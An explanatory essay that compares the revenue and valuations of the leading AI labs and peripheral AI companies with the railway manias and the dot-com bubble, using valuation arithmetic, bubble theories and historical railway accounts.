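# Frontier AI labs' revenue and the valuations of other AI companies, compared with the railway and dot-com bubbles

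## What the comparison claims and the terms it needs

*An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, at an annual rate of about $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Many other companies have raised money on the promise of AI, and investors value some of them at billions of dollars although they sell little or nothing. Some observers conclude that any AI bubble is in these other companies, not in the two leaders. Earlier technology booms, especially the railway booms of the nineteenth century and the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, offer a way to check how plausible that is.

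Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data-software company Databricks, told a conference that companies worth billions "with zero revenue" were clearly a bubble, Fortune (2025) reported. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, doubted that start-ups that had barely begun work could keep raising money at valuations of tens of billions of dollars, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis thinks startups are in the midst of an 'AI bubble'*. Both men run large AI businesses and see the bubble in other companies, which is a reason to check their claims against the figures.

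Some people who suspect a bubble think it lies outside the start-ups. The economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, are worried about the very large cloud companies that are paying for the data centres. They estimate that these companies need $13 trillion to $18 trillion of revenue over ten years to justify their spending. If they are right, overpriced start-ups are a fairly small part of the problem. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a survey of methods for detecting a bubble in AI, does not say where a bubble would be and concludes only that the risk probably differs between layers of the industry.

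### The two groups of companies

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models. The comparison rests mainly on Anthropic and OpenAI because each has its own revenue and valuation. Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, also build such models, but inside larger companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, earns money from its Gemini models partly through search advertising and cloud contracts, much of which it would have sold anyway, so outsiders can't tell how much revenue the models bring in. xAI belongs to SpaceX, whose valuation also covers its rocket launch and satellite internet businesses, so xAI has no separate valuation to compare with its revenue.

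The other AI companies, or the periphery, include application makers, such as the coding company Cognition and the search company Perplexity, and newer model developers, such as Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence. They also include neoclouds, which are companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips, and small listed companies whose share prices depend largely on hopes for AI. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and large cloud companies such as Microsoft are neither frontier labs nor part of the periphery, since they had big and profitable businesses before the boom.

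Sources draw the boundaries between these groups differently. PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026) argues that Databricks should not be grouped with the frontier labs, as it often is, because it is mainly a data-infrastructure company. Bessemer Venture Partners and Newcomer's *The AI 100* (2026), a ranking of private AI companies, includes the payments company Stripe and the weapons maker Anduril, whose valuations depend on much besides AI. The choice of boundary also changes the totals. Buchanan's *The Top Private AI-Native Companies Are Worth Over $3.5+ Trillion Combined* (2026) attributes $1.974 trillion of that ranking's $3.6 trillion to "AI labs". Anthropic and OpenAI account for $1.817 trillion of this, so the remaining $157 billion must belong to other model developers, which count as followers in this comparison.

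### The earlier booms

In the British railway mania of the 1840s, investors rushed to buy shares in new railway companies, each of which needed an Act of Parliament before it could build. Share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, but by 1850 they had fallen below their 1843 level.

The American railroad busts had more to do with debt than with a craze for shares. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific, a railroad it was financing. A financial panic and a long depression followed, and many railroads stopped paying their lenders.

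Twenty years later, in February 1893, the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad failed. Several of the country's largest systems, including the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe, also failed within the year. Court-appointed receivers eventually ran about a quarter of American track.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes the dot-com bubble as the closest parallel in listed shares. Investors bid up internet companies until March 2000, including Commerce One, which reached a valuation of $21 billion on minimal revenue (Smith 2025, *Everyone’s wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*). Prices then collapsed, and four years later 85% to 95% of the optical fibre that telecommunications companies had laid in the 1990s was still unused.

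### Revenue, margins and multiples

This section uses two invented companies to explain the financial terms. Leader develops general AI models. Follower sells a program for lawyers that runs on Leader's models.

Revenue is the value of what a company sells in a period. Over the past twelve months, Leader had revenue of $18 billion and Follower had $72 million. Both tripled their monthly sales during the year, so these totals understate what they sell now. Last month Leader sold $2.5 billion and Follower $10 million. Multiplying those figures by twelve gives run-rate revenue of $30 billion for Leader and $120 million for Follower. Start-ups often call this figure ARR, for annual recurring revenue, even where customers are free to leave. Because the run rate is based on one month, a one-off order of $1 million in that month would add $12 million to Follower's figure.

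Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI company includes the computing that answers their requests. Leader's direct costs over the year were $9 billion, so its gross margin is 50%. Operating margin is the share left after subtracting other running costs as well, such as research, model training, salaries and marketing. These came to $13.5 billion, so Leader made a loss of $4.5 billion and its operating margin is minus 25%.

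Follower has the same operating margin but a different mix of costs. It had direct costs of $54 million, mostly fees to Leader for the use of its models, and other costs of $36 million. Its gross margin is therefore only 25%, which leaves 25 cents of each dollar of revenue for other costs, such as programmers' salaries. Leader could cut its loss by training fewer models, at least until competitors overtook it, but Follower can't do much to raise its gross margin unless Leader charges less or Follower's own customers pay more. The fees Follower pays are also part of Leader's revenue, so trouble at enough companies like Follower would eventually reduce Leader's sales.

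A valuation is a price for a whole company, calculated from the price of part of it. For a listed company, it is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. For a private company, it usually comes from the latest funding round. If an investor pays $120 million for a twentieth of Follower, the whole company is valued at $2.4 billion, even though nobody has offered to buy the rest at that price. Such figures can be well out of date. Bessemer Venture Partners and Newcomer put Anthropic at $965 billion a week before its shares began trading, while Kiplinger's *AI Start-Ups Keep Soaring Higher* had put it at $1.2 trillion in October. At the end of the first day of trading, 19 November 2026, its market value was about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026).

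The sales multiple is a company's valuation divided by its annual or run-rate revenue. If investors value Leader at $600 billion and Follower at $2.4 billion, both have a multiple of 20 on run-rate revenue. On the past year's revenue both multiples would be about 33, so a comparison between companies has to use the same kind of revenue for each. Early in 2026 PitchBook calculated a multiple of 42 for OpenAI, from a valuation of $840 billion and revenue of $20 billion. By late August the run rate had passed $40 billion on You and Bye's figures, while Kiplinger's table still listed the valuation at $852 billion in October. Those two numbers give a multiple of about 21, half the earlier figure, because revenue had doubled while the valuation had hardly changed.

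### What counts as a bubble

In this comparison, a bubble is a rise in prices beyond what reasonable expectations of future profit support, followed by a large fall. The definition needs both parts because a high price may turn out to be justified, and a fall may result from bad news that no one could reasonably have expected.

Under this definition, nobody can confirm a bubble until prices have fallen. Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues that no one can reliably recognise one beforehand either. In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), he defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline" (quoted in the slides *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, 2018). Fama doubts that such declines can be predicted, because if prices were clearly too high, investors would stop buying and the bubble could not grow.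 His evidence is that markets that have risen steeply do not go on to earn unusually low returns on average. Robert Shiller, who shared the economics prize with Fama that year, is well known for believing in bubbles.

Fama was not persuaded by the people who foresaw the dot-com crash. According to a 2013 account by the radio station WNIN, he said that after every crash the media find somebody who predicted it and never check that person's other predictions. He said he would be convinced if Shiller could call the next ten bubbles, and Shiller thought he probably could if he lived long enough. The two also used the word "bubble" differently. Shiller's *Speculative Asset Prices* defines a bubble by the way enthusiasm spreads. News of rising prices excites investors, who pass on their excitement along with stories that seem to justify the rise. One can look for that process without knowing when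 it will end.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) tested the objection in *Bubbles for Fama*, using American industries from 1926 to 2014 and sectors in other countries from 1985 to 2014. Fama was right that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices did not predict unusually low returns on average, but it did predict a much higher chance of a crash. Both findings can be true because large gains can offset the crashes. If, hypothetically, half of all steep rises ended in a loss of 50% and the other half continued to a gain of 70%, the average return would be 10% despite the high risk of a crash. The researchers also found that features of a rise such as volatility, heavy trading and the issue of new shares help to forecast a crash.

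Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, has made the kind of forecast that Fama distrusts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, reports that he sees a 70% chance that the US stock market was already in an AI bubble in November 2026. Lamont looks for four signs: overvaluation, a widespread belief that there is a bubble, inflows of new money, and companies selling more stock than they buy back. The fourth sign was missing in January, but by his count American companies issued a net $2.4 trillion of stock in the twelve months to 12 November. Of that, $2.2 trillion is the full market value of SpaceX, which listed in June. Without SpaceX the figure is $192 billion, and Lamont calls the question of how to treat SpaceX "tough". His estimate concerns the stock market as a whole, but many of the companies that worry Ghodsi and Hassabis are not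 publicly traded.

### Three meanings of divergence

People who say that the labs and the other AI companies have diverged may mean any of three things:

- A revenue gap: the leading companies have large and growing sales, while most followers have little.
- A price gap: investors pay more for followers than for leaders, relative to their sales and growth.
- An outcome gap: the followers' valuations collapse, while the leaders' sales and valuations hold.

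Each can occur without the others, as the invented pair of companies shows. In every row of the table, investors expect the two companies to grow equally fast.

| Case | Run-rate revenue, Leader / Follower | Sales multiple, Leader / Follower | Valuation now, Leader / Follower | Valuation two years later, Leader / Follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue gap only | $30bn / $0.12bn | 20 / 20 | $600bn / $2.4bn | $300bn / $1.2bn |
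| Price gap only | $30bn / $20bn | 20 / 60 | $600bn / $1,200bn | $300bn / $600bn |
| Outcome gap only | $30bn / $20bn | 20 / 20 | $600bn / $400bn | $600bn / $20bn |

With only a revenue gap, Follower is tiny, but investors pay the same per dollar of sales for both companies, and both later lose half their value. With only a price gap, the companies are of similar size and investors pay three times as much per dollar of Follower's sales, but both valuations again fall by the same percentage. An outcome gap requires trouble that strikes only one company. For example, Follower may have borrowed heavily to buy chips, and its lenders may refuse to renew the loans. Its shares could then become nearly worthless even if its customers stay, while Leader carries on as before.

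A revenue gap is the easiest of these to establish. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* cites a count of 34 AI start-ups in which Anthropic and OpenAI earned 89% of the revenue.

A price gap is harder to identify, because a fast-growing company should have a higher multiple. Suppose Follower's multiple is 60 and Leader's is 20, but investors have good reason to expect Follower's sales to grow sixfold next year and Leader's only to double. Each company then costs ten times next year's sales, so there is no price gap. The multiple can't be calculated for companies with no revenue, which are the ones Ghodsi had in mind. A price gap would not by itself prove a bubble. Fama's objection applies here, because investors may know something about the followers that the accounts do not yet show.

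An outcome gap is visible only after a crash, but choosing the leaders then can make a gap appear where there is none, because people tend to pick the survivors. The lists of leaders and followers therefore have to come from before the crash. Counting failures can also mislead. If twenty companies like Follower each have a one-in-twenty chance of being worth $48 billion and are otherwise worth nothing, $2.4 billion is a fair price for each, even though about nineteen will probably fail. It is sounder to compare the change in the followers' total value with the change in the leaders' total value.

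The hypothesis is that a revenue gap may be ordinary in technology booms, while a price gap or an outcome gap would be unusual. It would be weaker if railway or internet followers regularly cost more than the leaders for the same sales and growth, or if the followers collapsed as a group while the leaders kept both their sales and their value.

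## Why theory expects leading and following companies to rise and fall together

A high sales multiple usually means that investors are paying for revenue the company does not have yet. The amount of revenue they expect can be estimated from the price. This calculation also helps explain why companies that depend on the same technology tend to gain and lose value together, and when they might not.

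### The revenue that a price requires

Suppose an investor buys shares in a company with a valuation of V and wants a return of r a year. After T years the company has to be worth V(1 + r)^T. By then investors will presumably value it on its profit, at a price-earnings ratio of P, which is the valuation divided by a year's profit. Profit is revenue, R, multiplied by the net margin, m, which is the share of revenue left after all costs and taxes. The later valuation is therefore R × m × P. Setting this equal to V(1 + r)^T gives the revenue the company will need:

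R = V(1 + r)^T / (m × P)

A company valued at $10 billion with revenue of $200 million would have to be worth $26.6 billion in seven years to return 15% a year. If it then has a net margin of 20% and a price-earnings ratio of 25, its valuation will be five times its revenue. It would therefore need revenue of about $5.3 billion, 27 times what it has today, which requires growth of about 60% a year.

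This assumes that the company never issues new shares, but companies that lose money usually have to. If new investors own 30% of the company after seven years, the original shares are only 70% of the whole and still have to be worth $26.6 billion. The whole company must then be worth $38 billion, which requires revenue of $7.6 billion. The other assumptions matter about as much:

| Assumption changed | Revenue required | Multiple of today's revenue | Growth needed per year |
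|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.3bn | 27 | 60% |
| New investors own 30% at the end | $7.6bn | 38 | 68% |
| Required return of 20%, not 15% | $7.2bn | 36 | 67% |
| Price-earnings ratio of 15, not 25 | $8.9bn | 44 | 72% |
| Net margin of 10%, not 20% | $10.6bn | 53 | 76% |
| Ten years, not seven | $8.1bn | 40 | 45% |

Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, uses a similar method in *Trillion Dollar Market Caps*. He estimates that a company with the chipmaker Nvidia's net margin of 53% would need revenue of $483 billion to justify a $5 trillion valuation. With the 5% margin of a good discount retailer and a lower return on shareholders' capital, it would need $8 trillion or more.

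Goldfarb and Kirsch report in *Bubbles and Crashes* that the share price of eToys, a low-margin online toy shop, implied a value of $7.7 billion in February 2000, on 1999 revenue of $30 million. To justify that value at the 6.2% margin of its established rival Toys "R" Us, eToys would have needed revenue of about $13 billion by 2007, under the example's other assumptions. Toys "R" Us took in about $11 billion a year, or $30 million a day.

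### Four reasons for joint movement

The required return, r, is the interest rate on safe loans plus an extra return for risk, and it is partly the same for every company. If either component rises, investors will pay less for the same future revenue. If r rises from 15% to 20% and nothing else changes, the $10 billion company falls to $7.4 billion, a loss of 26%. A company that will reach its later valuation in two years instead of seven loses only 8%. Both fall, but the one with more distant profits falls further. That is often a follower, although a lab that expects to lose money for years faces the same risk.

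Investors also share beliefs about how big the market for a technology will become. Cornell and Damodaran (2020) argue in *The Big Market Delusion* that a big market attracts overconfident founders and backers, each sure that their own company will win. Each company's valuation may look plausible by itself, even though the revenues needed to justify them all add up to more than customers will ever spend. When investors notice this and lower their estimate of the market's size, the lower estimate applies to every company in that market.

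*The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion* (Damodaran, 2019) uses online advertising as an example. In August 2015 Damodaran calculated the revenue each listed company in the business would need by 2025. Facebook needed $129 billion and the whole group $523 billion, against his optimistic forecast of $466 billion for all online advertising. The excess was fairly small, since his forecast assumed that half of all advertising would be online by 2025, and a share of 56% would have covered the whole group's needs. No crash followed, and by 2019 Damodaran saw at most a slow correction.

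Many followers are valuable because they might one day lead. Suppose leading a market will be worth $500 billion, the present leader has an 80% chance of staying in front, and ten followers each have a 2% chance of replacing it. Ignoring interest, the leader is worth $400 billion and each follower $10 billion. If investors decide that leadership will be worth only $250 billion, all eleven companies lose half their value, even though the followers' own businesses haven't changed.

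But the same arithmetic can also move their valuations in opposite directions. Suppose leadership is still worth $500 billion and the leader's chance of keeping it rises to 98%, which leaves each follower with a 0.2% chance. The leader's value rises 23% and each follower's falls 90%. This outcome gap can occur without any mispricing.

Investors may overestimate such chances. In *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon*, excessreturnspod reports Damodaran's explanation that people remember Amazon's success as more obvious than it was, regret missing it, and then buy other shares for fear of missing the next one.

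Funding can also become scarce for everyone at once. The same funds often back many companies, so heavy losses on some leave less money for the rest. A company that spends more than it earns has to keep selling shares. If it needs $1 billion and is valued at $10 billion before the sale, the new investors get 9% of the company. If its valuation has dropped to $2 billion, they get a third. Earlier investors then own less of the company, so it needs more revenue to give them the return they wanted, and the next sale becomes harder.

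Internet retailers went through this in 2000. eToys' share price fell from $86 in February to $6.25 in November, and the company closed in March 2001. According to Damodaran, more than two-thirds of listed internet retailers failed as they ran out of cash and could not raise more. A profitable leader can wait for investors to come back, but one that is still losing money needs them as much as the followers do, unless it has enough cash to last until then.

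### A boom and a fall without irrational investors

Companies' shares can boom and fall together without overconfidence. In the mathematical model in Pástor and Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), investors make the best possible use of what they know, and the shares of innovative companies still rise steeply and then drop.

The model has an old economy, which holds nearly all the wealth, and a tiny new economy that tries out a new technology. Investors don't know how productive the technology is. Their best guess at the start is that it brings no gain, but they could be badly wrong in either direction, and they learn by watching the new economy's results. The old economy adopts the technology permanently if the expected gain comes to outweigh the risk and the cost of switching.

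Early on, this uncertainty makes new-economy shares more valuable. Growth compounds, so a good surprise adds more than an equally large bad surprise takes away. For example, $100 that grows at 5% a year becomes $163 after ten years, but an even chance of 0% or 10% growth gives an average of $180. The risk also matters little to investors, because the new economy is still so small that they can spread their money and would hardly notice if it failed.

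As adoption becomes likely, that protection disappears. If the whole economy is going to run on the technology, a disappointment will hurt almost every company at once, and investors can't avoid the loss by holding a mix of shares. Economists call this systematic risk, and investors want a higher return for bearing it.

Before adoption, uncertainty adds ½A²σ² to the logarithm of the new economy's price relative to its capital, where σ² is the variance of the estimated productivity gain and A is larger the more time the gain has to compound. After adoption, the term becomes ½A²(1 − 2γ)σ², where γ measures how much investors dislike risk. Pástor and Veronesi set γ at 4, which makes the part in brackets −7, so the same uncertainty now lowers the log price by seven times as much as it used to raise it.

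Good news about the technology therefore pushes share prices up by raising expected profits, but also pushes them down by making adoption more likely, which raises the return that investors require. In the new economy, the effect on profits is stronger at first, so share prices boom, and they fall when the effect on required returns becomes stronger. Old-economy shares also lose value, but less.

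Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 possible histories, and the old economy adopted the technology in about 2% of them. In those histories, the new economy's valuation fell for five years after its peak, on average. Investors in the model never expect such a fall because they do not know which history they are in, and across all 50,000 histories they earn the returns they expected. The pattern looks regular in hindsight because people study the technologies that succeeded. This rise and fall is not a bubble if a bubble means prices beyond reasonable expectations.

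The researchers tested the model on American railroads between 1830 and 1861, using monthly prices from the New York Stock Exchange. They argue that large-scale adoption came around 1857, soon after the first railroad bridge crossed the Mississippi. From June 1853 to October 1857, railroad shares lost 58% and other shares lost 34%. Railroad shares also went from being more expensive than other shares, relative to dividends, to being cheaper. Their price fell from 24.9 times yearly dividends in 1846 to 6.5 times in 1857, while the ratio for other shares fell from 14.0 to 9.1.

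They also estimated that the railroads' beta, a measure of how strongly their shares moved with the rest of the market, rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856. This is probably their most useful result, because theories of irrational enthusiasm give no particular reason for beta to rise.

But the railroad evidence is thin. Before 1848, no month has usable returns for more than five railroads, and each estimate of beta uses only 36 months of data. The choice of 1857 also depends partly on the price movements that adoption is supposed to explain. There was also a banking panic that year, although Pástor and Veronesi cite research suggesting that share prices began to fall several months before it. Their internet data is much better, and it shows that the beta of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index doubled between 1997 and 2002.

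Pástor and Veronesi's model treats the new economy as a single block, which is the main difficulty in using it to judge whether leading and following companies will diverge. They compared railroads with other companies, not strong railroads with weak ones. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* cites their model to support its view that AI has "localized bubble dynamics", but a model that doesn't divide the new economy into layers does little to show which layer is in trouble.

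Pástor and Veronesi mention a test by Hoberg and Phillips, who studied industry booms from 1972 to 2004. It strongly supported the model in competitive industries but not in concentrated ones. The model may therefore fit AI less well, because two labs earn most of the revenue of AI start-ups. It also leaves out large investments, so it can't explain why companies laid so much fibre that nobody used. Pástor and Veronesi accept that irrationality may have played a part in that overbuilding.

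### Disagreement, stories and inexperienced investors

Everyone in that model has the same beliefs. *Understanding Speculative Bubbles* (Werner, 2026) sets out a theory in which investors disagree about what a share is worth and pessimists can't easily bet against it. To do so, they have to sell the share short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. If that is difficult or forbidden, pessimists can only stay away, and optimists set the price. Edward Miller was among the first to argue this, in 1977.

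A year later, Harrison and Kreps pointed out that a share's price can rise above what even the most optimistic investor thinks it is worth. Suppose a company will announce test results next year, and two investors, Ann and Ben, both think good and bad results are equally likely. Ann, who reacts more strongly to news, would value a share at $80 after good results and $20 after bad ones. Ben would value it at $60 or $40. Each therefore thinks a share is worth $50 today.

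But next year the owner can sell to whichever of them values it more. If the results are good, Ann will buy it for $80, and if they are bad, Ben will buy it for $40. The average is $60, so either of them would pay $60 now for a share that both value at $50. Werner calls the extra $10 a speculative bubble, and it exists only because the share can be resold.

The extra amount should be largest where opinions differ most and short selling is hardest, conditions more typical of new companies than of established ones. Werner considers the dot-com boom the most prominent recent case, partly because restrictions on newly issued shares limited short selling. But a rapid price rise with sharp disagreement and heavy trading doesn't always lead to a crash. Tesla's share price rose by about 600% in 2020 under those conditions, and no major crash followed.

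In January 2026, Werner was undecided about whether AI shares were in a bubble. Investors had put in huge sums, but there was little evidence of short selling, and the case for a bubble of this kind was limited without many pessimists. That argument is weaker for start-ups, because even pessimistic outsiders have practically no way to short private shares. Private shares are also hard to resell, so the price in a funding round may be only what the keenest investor was willing to pay.

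Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 to explain why some technologies set off speculation and others do not. Some of these, such as polyester and the laser, never had a boom and bust. They then checked their explanation against 30 more recent technologies. In their account, a bubble is more likely when nobody knows which businesses will profit and when investors can buy pure-play companies, whose fortunes depend closely on the new technology. It is also more likely when a convincing story is spreading, such as "get big fast" in internet retailing, and when inexperienced investors are entering the market.

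The history of electric lighting suggests that bubbles depend on investors having easy access to the market. In 1879 Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with arc lamps. His company and its local imitators raised money from wealthy businessmen who knew one another, the shares hardly traded, and there was no bubble. In London, investors could buy shares on two weeks' credit, and many companies formed to exploit electric light, some using Brush's system. In mid-May 1882 the shares of the main Brush company in London lost £600,000 in value in three days.

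In their wider study, Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if inexperienced investors and a recognisable story accompanied it, so their finding that both accompany bubbles is partly true by definition. The comparison of Cleveland and London avoids that problem, but it is one case, and the two cities differed in other ways.

### When followers could stay expensive

Investors in a new technology don't know how much profit it will produce or which companies will earn it. News about the total profit tends to move the valuations of leaders and followers in the same direction, while news about who will earn it moves them apart. An outcome gap is therefore most likely if it becomes clear who the leaders are while investors still have high hopes for the technology.

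When the US Supreme Court upheld Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents, it shut his rivals out of the market. Goldfarb and Kirsch argue that this lowered the expected value of the rivals' businesses, although it was still unclear how the telephone would make money. They think knowing who will profit makes a bubble less likely, because there are fewer competing stories for investors to believe. Goldfarb told Maryland Today that a bubble bursts when the uncertainty is resolved in a way that makes the story untenable.

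On this reasoning, followers should become cheap once investors know which companies are the leaders. They could reasonably stay expensive if the leaders might lose their position, for example because customers can switch easily or a new kind of model might overtake the present ones. They could also stay expensive if they serve a different market. A company that sells software to lawyers might do well whichever lab leads, and it might deserve a higher sales multiple than the lab if it will keep more of each dollar of sales as profit.

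One way to test such prices is to add up the chances of leading that they imply. Suppose again that leadership is worth $500 billion and the leader is valued at $400 billion, which implies an 80% chance. If the ten followers are valued at $50 billion each and have no other source of value, their prices imply a 10% chance each, and the total is 180%. Only one company can lead, so at least some of these prices are too high.

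The sum does not show which companies are overpriced, and the leader may be one of them. In November 2025, Damodaran thought the big market delusion was most visible among developers of large language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. He put the developers' combined price at $1.5 trillion or more, and their combined revenue at less than $100 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together have since passed $100 billion in revenue, but the objection applies to leaders as much as to followers.

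One can extend Pástor and Veronesi's reasoning to single companies, although they did not do so themselves. A start-up trying an unusual design may keep a high valuation because its risk is specific to that company, and investors can spread it by holding many companies. A follower that will succeed only if the whole economy adopts AI carries the systematic risk that lowers valuations, so only high expected profits could justify a high one.

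Disagreement among investors is the clearest way for shares to become mispriced. Shares in following companies can stay overpriced for as long as opinions keep shifting and pessimists can't sell short, even if everyone agrees which companies are the leaders. Werner notes that such a bubble may fade as investors learn from results, but can last indefinitely if their initial beliefs ruled out the truth. The best evidence of this kind of bubble would be a share price that falls, without bad news about the business, when the share becomes easier to borrow or early holders become free to sell.

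A shortage of pure-play companies might have a similar effect. Until Anthropic listed in November 2026, ordinary investors had few direct ways to buy into a frontier lab, and some may have bought shares in small AI companies instead. If so, those shares should lose value relative to Anthropic's now that investors can buy the leader directly.

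## What railway accounts and share prices show

British investors in 1845 could buy shares in many companies whose only business was railways. Some were established companies that carried passengers and paid dividends, such as the Great Western, the Midland and the lines that merged in 1846 to form the London and North Western. Others were new and had done little more than publish a route and collect deposits. In this comparison, the established companies are the leaders and the new ones are the followers. American railroads offer a second test, because several of the largest went bankrupt in the 1890s.

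### Prices fell while revenue grew

*Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) reports that an index of British railway shares fell 66%, from a peak of 1,984 on 8 August 1845 to 673 on 19 April 1850. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) tracks the established railway companies separately, with an index that starts at 1,000 in January 1843. That index fell 57%, from 1,717 on 8 August 1845 to 734 at the end of 1850. Shares in large companies in other industries, such as banks, insurers and docks, fell about 3% between the same two dates.

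The railways had kept their customers. The table uses industry figures from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). The last column divides each year's revenue by the total capital invested up to then.

| Year | Miles open | Capital invested | Revenue | Revenue per mile | Revenue / capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 2,044 | £67.5m | £4.5m | £2,202 | 6.7% |
| 1845 | 2,441 | £88.5m | £6.1m | £2,499 | 6.9% |
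| 1847 | 3,945 | £167.3m | £8.4m | £2,129 | 5.0% |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £245.8m | £12.7m | £1,918 | 5.2% |
| 1855 | 8,280 | £297.6m | £20.5m | £2,476 | 6.9% |

Railway revenue rose every year from 1843 to 1850, including the worst years for share prices. It doubled between 1845 and 1850, but capital nearly tripled and average revenue per mile fell 23%. Some of the fall in revenue relative to capital was temporary, because companies spend money on a railway for years before it opens. By 1855 the ratio was back at its 1845 level.

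Campbell and Turner (2015) report in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* that railway dividends rose from 4.7% of shareholders' paid-in capital in 1843 to 7.0% in 1847, then fell to 2.7% by the end of 1850. By 1870 they had not come close to the 1847 level again. Share prices began to fall about two years before dividends did, so an investor who watched only revenue and dividends would have seen little sign of trouble until 1847.

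### Old and new lines in the accounts

Campbell and Turner also compare companies that existed before 1843 with those founded from 1844 onwards:

| Average per company | Established, 1843 | Established, 1850 | New, 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles of track | 36 | 153 | 40 |
| Revenue per mile | £3,603 | £2,559 | £1,565 |
| Profit per mile | £1,811 | £1,231 | £691 |
| Return on capital | 4.7% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
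| Dividend / paid-in capital | 4.8% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

The financial rows use the accounts of 30 established companies in 1843, 12 in 1850 and only six new ones, so the last column is only approximate. The revenue of an established company with average track length and average revenue per mile would have grown from about £130,000 in 1843 to £390,000 in 1850, partly through mergers, but its return on capital fell by almost a third.

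The early lines already served the most populous districts, so later ones had to go through emptier country or run close to existing track. Competition also pushed down fares. The average third-class fare per mile on the established lines fell by a quarter between 1843 and 1850.

The York and North Midland, one of the lines run by George Hudson, the "Railway King", shows how this could ruin a good company. The accounting historians Arnold and McCartney, cited by Campbell and Turner, estimate that its return on equity in 1850 was 10.1% for the network it had before the boom and minus 0.3% for the lines it added. If shareholders had, for example, £1 million in the old network and £2 million in the new lines, the old network would earn £101,000 and the new lines would lose £6,000. The return on the whole £3 million would be only 3.2%, even though ticket sales on the new lines would add to the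 company's revenue.

Charlotte Brontë owned shares in this company. In a letter from the end of 1849, which Odlyzko quotes, she wrote that they had cost £50 at first, had once reached £120 and were now at £20. That is a fall of 83% from the peak. Charles Darwin had most of his railway money in the London and North Western, the strongest of the leading railways, which was then down about 55%.

### Why the established companies kept building

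Campbell and Turner argue that the established companies had little choice but to build or buy many of the poor lines, although the losses look like bad management. They compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by expanding, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if none expanded.

The London and South Western had no competitor on its route from London to Southampton in 1843. By 1850 a passenger could travel most of the way on the Great Western and use the London and South Western only for the last 32 miles. The detour added about eight miles to a journey of 80, but a low fare could easily make up for the extra distance. The Great Western needed only a short extension to take this traffic.

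To measure competition across the country, the researchers entered the routes from Bradshaw's railway timetables for 1843 and 1850 into a computer. They removed each stretch of line between neighbouring stations in turn and calculated the shortest way round. In 1843, 67% of stretches had no substitute. By 1850, only 18% of the same lines had none.

They then estimated how much competition the established companies would have faced if they had behaved differently. If they had neither merged nor expanded, and rivals had built the new lines instead, the average company would have been free of competition from other companies on 46% of its routes. Mergers alone would have raised this to 55%, and the mergers and building that actually took place raised it to 66%. Building increased the share from 23% to 49% for the London and North Western, and from 19% to 37% for the Midland. The Great Western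 gained nothing by this measure, ending up with 66% compared with 67% if it had done nothing.

Larger companies were also more profitable in 1850. Among the 17 with usable figures, companies with a 10% larger network tended to earn a return on capital about 3% higher, for example 3.4% instead of 3.3%. This is weak evidence that expansion paid, because the biggest companies already owned many of the best routes. The calculation of what would have happened without expansion also has a problem, because it assumes that someone else would have built the same lines.

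That assumption is the main point of dispute. McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, replies that the established railways began the expansion and carried out most of it. If so, they helped create the threat they were responding to, and their managers deserve more of the blame. Both sides agree that the established railways spent heavily on poor lines at their shareholders' expense.

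Leading railways also took on smaller companies' risk by contract, often guaranteeing their shareholders a fixed dividend in return for long-term use of the line. A railway that guaranteed 6% on £500,000 of shares owed £30,000 a year. If the line earned only £10,000, the railway had to pay the other £20,000 from its own profits. In October 1848 several leading railways announced that they would not go ahead with much of their planned construction, but by then most of the money had gone.

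### Shares bought by instalments

New companies usually sold part-paid shares. The buyer paid a deposit, on average less than 10% of the full cost, and owed the rest in instalments, known as calls, which the company could demand as it built the line. Such a share should trade at roughly the value of a fully paid share minus the present value of the remaining calls.

Suppose a share costs £20, with a £2 deposit and the remaining £18 due later. If investors think the fully paid share will be worth £22, the part-paid share should sell for about £4, ignoring interest. The first buyer has doubled his money, although the railway is worth only 10% more than it costs. If investors later lower their estimate to £19, a fall of 14%, the part-paid share drops from £4 to £1, a loss of 75%. If the estimate falls to £17, the buyer would do better to abandon the share than to pay the remaining £18, provided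 the company lets him.

In *Bubbles and Leverage*, Campbell (2011) tested whether investors priced the shares this way, using prices for 868 securities from 442 railway companies between 1843 and 1850. Some companies had both fully paid and part-paid shares on the market, and the prices of almost every such pair fit the expected relationship once unpaid calls were included. Shareholders were also more likely to miss a call when the payment exceeded what the share would be worth afterwards.

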